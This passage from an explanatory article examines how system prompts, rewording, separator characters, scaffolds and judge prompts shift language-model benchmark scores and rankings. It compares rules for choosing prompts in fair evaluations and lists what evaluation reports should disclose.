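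Another problem with the GSM8K result is that it may reflect random sampling rather than the date. Each model's answers were sampled at its default temperature with a fixed random seed, so the same date always gave the same answers. But a new date slightly changes the probabilities, and once one word differs, the rest of the solution can too. Each date may in effect have produced a new random sample of solutions. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 10% of the problems and always gets the same result on the rest. On 132 problems, resampling alone would give its score a standard deviation of 1.4 points and an expected range of about 8 points over 366 runs. The average GSM8K range in the study was 7.75 points. To separate the effect of the date from this randomness, the researchers would have to run one date with many seeds.

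The same doubt applies to the finding that step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to the date, since those answers were also randomly sampled. It doesn't apply to the ordinary multiple-choice results, which involved no sampling.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than other technical sources of variation, but the difference is small. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing the batch size (the number of questions processed at once) produced a standard deviation of 0.61% of the average score, compared with 0.78% for the date. Batch size affects only tiny rounding errors in the calculation, not the prompt, so rounding errors alone can change many of the uncertain answers.

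The GPT-5.1 result is also hard to interpret because something else on OpenAI's servers could have changed during the week. The study is good evidence that a trivial change to a system prompt can reorder models that are nearly tied on a small test. It gives no reason to think that a date in the system prompt could move Llama 3.1 8B, at 67%, past Qwen3-Next.

### Large drops that keep the order and small shifts that change it

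Two studies that varied the user's message show that a prompt's average effect is a poor guide to whether it will change a ranking.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions. When they replaced words with synonyms, MMLU scores fell by an average of 7.72 points, yet the models' ranking barely changed. The rankings before and after had a Kendall's τ of 0.98. This statistic equals 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that swap, so only about 1% of the 253 pairs swapped. The published scores show two clear swaps, in which GPT-4.1 mini overtook gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 4B overtook Llama 3.2 3B. The models in each pair had been less than 1 point apart.

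The order held because the models lost similar amounts. The 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions lost 9.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A loss shared by all these models doesn't affect their ranking, so only the small differences between their losses could reorder them.

The models may have lost similar amounts partly because the new questions were harder for everyone. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. The smallest models lost little, probably because their scores were already low. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% before the change, which is worse than guessing.

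*MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. In its test, 15 models summarised 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual prompt with a role and some context, and one that asked for four specific sections. The average score rose only from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.694 with the most specific. But individual models moved by up to seven places in the ranking, and the average τ between prompts was 0.683, which means about 16% of pairs of models swapped order.

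The two results fit together once we compare the prompt effects with the distances between models:

| | MMLU with synonyms | Summaries of EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 | 15 |
| Average change in score | −7.7 points | +0.021 (generic to specific prompt) |
| Variation in the models' scores | Losses differ by about 0.7 points among the 18 better models | Median range of 0.034 across prompts |
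| Average distance between neighbours | 3.3 points | 0.017 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.98 | 0.68 |

On the summaries, changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by twice the average gap between adjacent models in the ranking. Many models in the middle were closer together than that average, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one of them several places. The best and worst groups remained separate with all three prompts.

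Dalerci and colleagues also checked how often models next to each other in their full ranking of 39 differed by more than the sampling error when the prompt stayed the same. Only 18% of these pairs did for summaries, and only 5% for question answering. Many of the swaps were therefore probably between models whose scores were already too close to separate. The researchers recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers, which seems right.

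Model rankings were also less stable on Kostić and colleagues' other two tests than on MMLU. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage of text, τ was 0.93 with synonyms and 0.87 with changed sentence structure. GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th place to 12th with synonyms. These ranks match the paper's scores for how similar each answer was to the correct one. On that measure, the four models that overtook GPT-4.1 nano had started within 0.4 points of it, and synonyms lowered their scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points less.

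Some prompt changes can reorder models even when their scores aren't close. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the user's message, such as a comma or a line break. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the character, the researchers could make any of the models they compared rank first.

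This is an extreme case, because the character could be chosen to best suit each model. A few bad characters can also account for much of the variation. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance. A score of 33% is barely above guessing, so GPT-4o may often have failed to give a letter. Telling Qwen which character separated the examples raised its accuracy by 14.2 points, which suggests that much of its loss didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

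Changing a judge model's prompt can also reorder the models. Judge scoring made rankings more stable in Hua and colleagues' study. However, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions changed models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons on a later version of SQuAD, with a τ of only 0.18. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On MT-Bench, the order never changed. The rankings used 100 examples per task, averaged over three samples. A score of 80% on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points, so the SQuAD models may have been too close to rank with any wording.

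### When the software around the model also changes

In an agent test, a model tries to complete a task over many steps, such as fixing a program or finding something on a website. The model works inside a scaffold, software that keeps track of the task, provides tools and turns the model's output into actions. The scaffold usually supplies the system prompt too, so changing the scaffold is a much bigger intervention than changing a sentence of the prompt.

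Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They distinguish between ranking complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, and ranking the models themselves. For models, they define reliability as

reliability = M / (M + I/n + S/k + E/(nk))

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of scaffolds. M, I, S and E are variances. M comes from lasting differences between models, I from some models being better at particular tasks, S from some models working better with particular scaffolds, and E from everything else. The formula leaves out any benefit that a scaffold gives all models equally, because that benefit can't change their order.

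On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A leaderboard can therefore help readers choose a system even if it is a poor guide to which model is best.

Adding more tasks wouldn't help much. Suppose S is as large as M and the leaderboard uses two scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. Using four scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.80. The same kind of limit applies when a tester adds questions but uses only one prompt. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more, raising the projected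 reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

These estimates are imprecise because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would match. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The study shows that the scaffold can change a model's rank, but it can't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the rest of the scaffold.

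The software surrounding a model can greatly change its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. That run used ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's software, the same model scored 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A competitor with a score between those two would rank above or below GPT-6 Astra depending on which score the table used. Constantin's title overstates the point, since the software still needed a model that could solve the puzzles. But a table that mixes scores from different software ranks each model together with its software.

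### Claims about models' opinions and values

Researchers also compare models' political views and values by giving the models surveys designed for people. These comparisons may be more fragile than rankings of knowledge, because survey questions have no correct answer to keep a model's responses stable when the prompt changes.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three sets of factual questions, including MMLU and ARC, and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They changed the user's prompt for each question in several ways and measured consistency as the share of versions that received the most common answer. If a model answers "agree" to three of four versions, its consistency is 0.75.

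The average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The difference depended on what changed:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
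| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order are suspiciously low. A model that knows the right answer should choose it wherever it appears, and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the date study answered 79% to 94% of ARC questions correctly. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, but don't say whether they did the same after reordering the options. If they compared only the letters, a model that chose the same correct answer after it moved from A to D would count as inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863, so opinion questions are still less stable, but by a smaller margin.

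The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen, the type of prompt change had its strongest statistical effect on ARC, a factual test, and its weakest on the Political Compass Test. Kamal and colleagues' summary table shows the strongest effects on the three opinion tests, but its figures are identical to those for Gemma, so it isn't evidence about all four models.

These results concern single answers, and they show that one answer is weak evidence of what a model "believes". A political score averages many answers, so random changes would partly cancel out, as they do in a score on MMLU. The changes wouldn't cancel out if a prompt pushed most answers in the same direction, for example by making a model more likely to agree with any statement. The study doesn't report whether the order of the models changed on any political or value scale.

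In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for newer models. They gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in English and Chinese. Repeated runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models, so the differences between models weren't just noise.

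Good agreement between repeats of one prompt doesn't show that another prompt would give the same result. Shao and colleagues found that the models' profiles depended on context, including the language. In Chinese, the models generally gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and less to fairness. The size of this shift differed between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4, so the language can change how two models compare. Some models also often failed to give a valid answer. Kimi-K2 failed on 34% of the items in English and 6% in Chinese, so its scores in the two languages are partly based on different questions.

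## Which prompt a fair comparison should use

When the ranking of two models depends on the prompt, a tester has to decide which prompt to use. The tester can give every model the same prompt, use the prompt each provider recommends, search for the best prompt for each model, or average scores over many prompts. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different winners even if nobody makes a mistake.

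### Four rules applied to two models

In the earlier two-model example, model A scored 70% without a system prompt and 74% with system prompt P, while model B scored 73% without a system prompt and 71% with P. Suppose the testers also try system prompt Q, and A scores 69% with it and B scores 72%. A's provider recommends no system prompt, and B's provider recommends Q.

| Rule | Question it answers | Model A | Model B | Winner |
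|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for all: none | Which model does better under equal treatment? | 70% | 73% | B by 3 |
| Same prompt for all: P | Same question | 74% | 71% | A by 3 |
| Same prompt for all: Q | Same question | 69% | 72% | B by 3 |
| Each provider's recommended prompt | Which model will do better in a typical product? | 70% | 72% | B by 2 |
| Best prompt found for each model | Which model has the higher attainable score? | 74% | 73% | A by 1 |
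| Average over the three options | Which model will do better if we don't know the prompt? | 71% | 72% | B by 1 |

On a 500-question test, a 1-point lead is only five answers, so the last two results could easily be due to chance. A larger test would reduce the noise, but the rules could still produce different winners, because one model can have the higher best score and the other the higher average.

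### The same prompt for every model

The best argument for a shared prompt is that no model gains because someone worked harder on its prompt. Using one also takes little effort and is easy to repeat. HELM, a benchmark framework from Stanford, usually tests all models with one simple prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) note in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that HELM's creators wanted to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

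The main objection is that a shared prompt may suit some models better than others. Aali and colleagues tested this with six models on seven of HELM's benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical tests. They compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives from DSPy, a program that builds and optimizes prompts. One put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, and another also told the model to reason step by step. For the other two, DSPy searched automatically for good worked examples, and for one of these it also searched for better instructions. Aali and colleagues don't say whether the instructions went into the system prompt or the user's message.

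These are the average accuracies on the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the five | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | +2.3 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | +5.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | +4.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | +7.0 points |
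| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | +12.6 points |

Qwen3 4B gained over 10 points more than o3-mini, so its gap to the top model fell from 23 points to 13. On five of the seven benchmarks, the order of the models changed when each one had its best prompt. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, o3-mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 points behind. That change is too large to be noise, although the final 0.6-point gap is well within it.

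The average scores are more reassuring, because they put the six models in the same order under all five kinds of prompt.

Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, not from tailoring the prompt to each model. The average score was 61.4% with DSPy's layout alone, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with the automatic searches. This probably explains why o3-mini gained so little, since it is a reasoning model and works through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to. Given the same HELM prompt, o3-mini therefore reasoned first while the other models mostly answered at once. But o3-mini was the only reasoning model in the study, so this is limited evidence about reasoning models in general.

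The problem also affects newer models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same short instruction to find the best move in chess puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 12 tokens per move and solved 11.6% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 1,529 tokens and solved 31.7%. Comparing these scores largely means comparing a model that reasoned with one that didn't.

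Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor solved 31.9%, almost the same as Luna. But 9.0% of its moves were illegal, compared with 0.5% of Luna's, even though every prompt listed the legal moves. Lesort and colleagues point out that bad formatting can cause illegal moves, so a clearer format instruction might have put Muse Spark well ahead.

### Each provider's recommended prompt

The best argument for using recommended prompts is that many developers follow the provider's advice, so the scores should be closer to what a product will achieve. Using these prompts also avoids testing a model in a way its provider warns against, such as giving DeepSeek-R1 a system prompt.

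The main objection is that providers benefit from high scores and can recommend whichever prompts produce them. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The leaderboard lets contributors specify their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others with their defaults changed the ranking meaningfully. A contributor can have the same effect without intending any harm, just by reporting the prompt that worked best. Embedding models don't hold conversations, so the size of the effect may be different for chat models, but their providers have the same incentive.

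A company's app prompt, the default in its chat template and its advice to developers can all differ, so it is often unclear which prompt counts as the recommended one. A score with any of them only roughly predicts how the model will perform in a product that adds its own instructions.

### The best prompt found for each model

The best argument for finding a good prompt for each model is that a poor prompt can hide an ability the model has. This argument is especially strong when the ability could be dangerous, because people who underestimate it may release the model without enough safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tells its testers, in a checklist, to try every prompt technique that could improve a model's performance.

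The same argument applies to a company that is choosing a model for one task and will optimize the prompt anyway. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five tasks from the software industry, first with one prompt for all the models and then with instructions optimized for each model separately. The rankings before and after optimization had an average Kendall's τ of 0.23, which means nearly 40% of the pairs of models swapped order. The order hardly changed for sorting requests to a digital assistant (τ = 0.95), but it mostly reversed for a chatbot that advises on products (τ = −0.40).

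Some of these swaps are probably due to luck, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once and compared candidate prompts on at most 100 questions. They also kept the models' names confidential, so others can't easily check the results.

The main objection to this rule is that "best" means only the best prompt a particular search found. A longer search or a different method might find a better one. Optimization can also fail. Lesort and colleagues tried six automatic methods on eight models, changing the instructions in the system message, the worked examples or both. Performance improved for some combinations of method and model, stayed the same for some and got worse for others.

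### Whether an optimized system prompt works on other models

If the best prompt for one model were also the best for the others, a tester could find it once and use it for all of them. Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, provide the most direct evidence on this for system prompts. They began with 300 short instructions written by people, such as "Let's think step by step", and had GPT-4o expand the collection to about 9,000. Their program then combined these into longer prompts and improved them over 25 rounds. Each round had three steps:

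1. A small model predicted how well each prompt would score, and the program discarded the worse half.
2. The program created new prompts by editing the best ones or combining them with others.
3. It tested 100 of the prompts on 42 benchmarks and used the scores to improve the small model's predictions.

The researchers ran this search separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B, all from 2024. On new questions from the same benchmarks, the optimized system prompts raised the average score by about 10% over an empty prompt. The gains were largest in mathematics and reasoning and smallest on questions about knowledge. The search also selected roles, such as "you are an AI assistant", less often than random selection would have.

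The paper's abstract reports that the optimized prompts generalize effectively across model families and sizes, but the detailed results are weaker. When the researchers moved a prompt to another model of similar size, it still helped, but much of the gain disappeared. On larger models from the same families, such as Llama 3.1 70B, the optimized system prompts alone brought no statistically significant gain, but combining them with optimized task instructions raised scores by 1.6%.

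Tuning a prompt on model A and then giving it to every model is likely to favour A, even though the test appears to treat the models equally. A shared prompt should be tuned either on all the models being compared or on none of them.

### Why choosing and testing need separate questions

Even for a single model, it is hard to tell which prompt is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests and ranked them on five random samples of questions. With 200 questions per sample, the results were:

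| Model | Test | Average rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

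The prompt rankings were fairly similar across samples, but the top prompt was rarely the same. Du and colleagues conclude that rankings are more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen.

Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it does more harm than choosing a prompt that is almost as good. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and any two prompts give different results on 20% of them. The luck specific to each prompt then has a standard deviation of √(0.20/(2 × 100)), or about 3.2 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear about 6 points better than it is.

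If the tester tries only three prompts on a second, equally capable model, that model's best score will be inflated by about 3 points. The first model would then seem 3 points better just because the tester tried more prompts. Scoring the chosen prompts on new questions removes this bias.

Testing on new questions can also reveal that a prompt search picked a poor prompt. Aali and colleagues' searches never used the final test questions, but for MMLU-Pro they had only 35 questions for comparing prompts. A score of 65% on 35 questions has a standard error of 8 points. On the final test, the prompt from the search that optimized both instructions and examples lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%, while the plain step-by-step prompt raised it to 68.5%.

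Du and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from a prompt's average score if its results vary a lot between samples, then choosing the prompt with the highest adjusted score. They compared this method with choosing the highest average in 18 combinations of model, test and sample size. On samples not used to choose the prompt, the penalty method did better in six cases, worse in four and the same in eight. It isn't clear that the penalty helps, and it doesn't replace testing on new questions.

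### An average over many prompts

An average across prompts is most useful when nobody knows which prompt the model will receive. Users of a public chatbot, for instance, phrase the same question in very different ways. Averaging also makes it harder for a provider to gain from one carefully chosen prompt.

The main objection is that the average depends on which prompts the tester includes. A prompt that no sensible developer would use can lower one model's average a lot, as the question mark between worked examples did for GPT-4o. The average also doesn't show how much each model's score varies between prompts.

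*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a US government report from February 2026, distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test, while "generalized accuracy" is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have given another result. NIST wants testers to state which of the two they are estimating.

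NIST applies this to questions, but testers can apply it to prompts too. In the example at the start of this section, B's lead over A is 3 points with no system prompt, −3 with P and 3 with Q. If those are the only options anyone will use, B is better by 1 point on average, apart from the noise in the questions. If they are a sample of the prompts that developers might write, the average lead has a standard error of 3.5/√3, or 2 points, from the choice of prompts. With such a small sample, we can't say which model would do better on other prompts. Adding questions wouldn't help, as in the earlier calculation of how to divide a budget.

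The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST used it on results from 22 language models. A tester could add terms for the prompt and for its interaction with the language model. The method often gives more precise estimates than a simple average, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

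### Official guidance on prompts

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most specific official advice on choosing a prompt. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts should depend on the goal. To find out what a model is capable of, testers may need to adapt the prompt, since one that works badly "tells you little about what that model could do".

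This is sensible, although identical scoring can still favour a model that already writes its answers in the form the program expects.

The guidance warns that tuning prompts on the questions used for the final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a few more set aside for early experiments. This split would be poor for comparing models on a small benchmark. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score of 70% on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points. The guidance also says that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. Lesort and colleagues kept half of their 1,118 puzzles for the final test, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

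NIST has also drafted a broader guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, which the international guidance builds on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says the draft was open for public comment until March 31, 2026.

### What a report should state

Developers disclose this information inconsistently. OpenAI stated which system prompt it used for its main gpt-oss results, but Anthropic didn't name the evaluation behind the 3% drop in Claude Code.

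Under the international guidance, testers should record the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings, as well as the settings they tried and discarded. For a public ranking, publishing each model's score with each prompt would be even better. Readers could then compare models by their scores under a shared prompt, their average score across prompts or their best score, without having to accept the tester's rule.

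At a minimum, a report that compares models should state:

- the full system prompt for each model, including any default text, or that there was none
- the chat template and its version
- any date that the template or provider inserted
- the scoring rule, including the judge's name and prompt if there was a judge
- the rate of unreadable replies for each model and prompt
- each model's prompt effect with its uncertainty, such as "+4 points, 95% interval +0.7 to +7.3"
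- how many prompts the testers tried on each model, and which questions they used to choose between them
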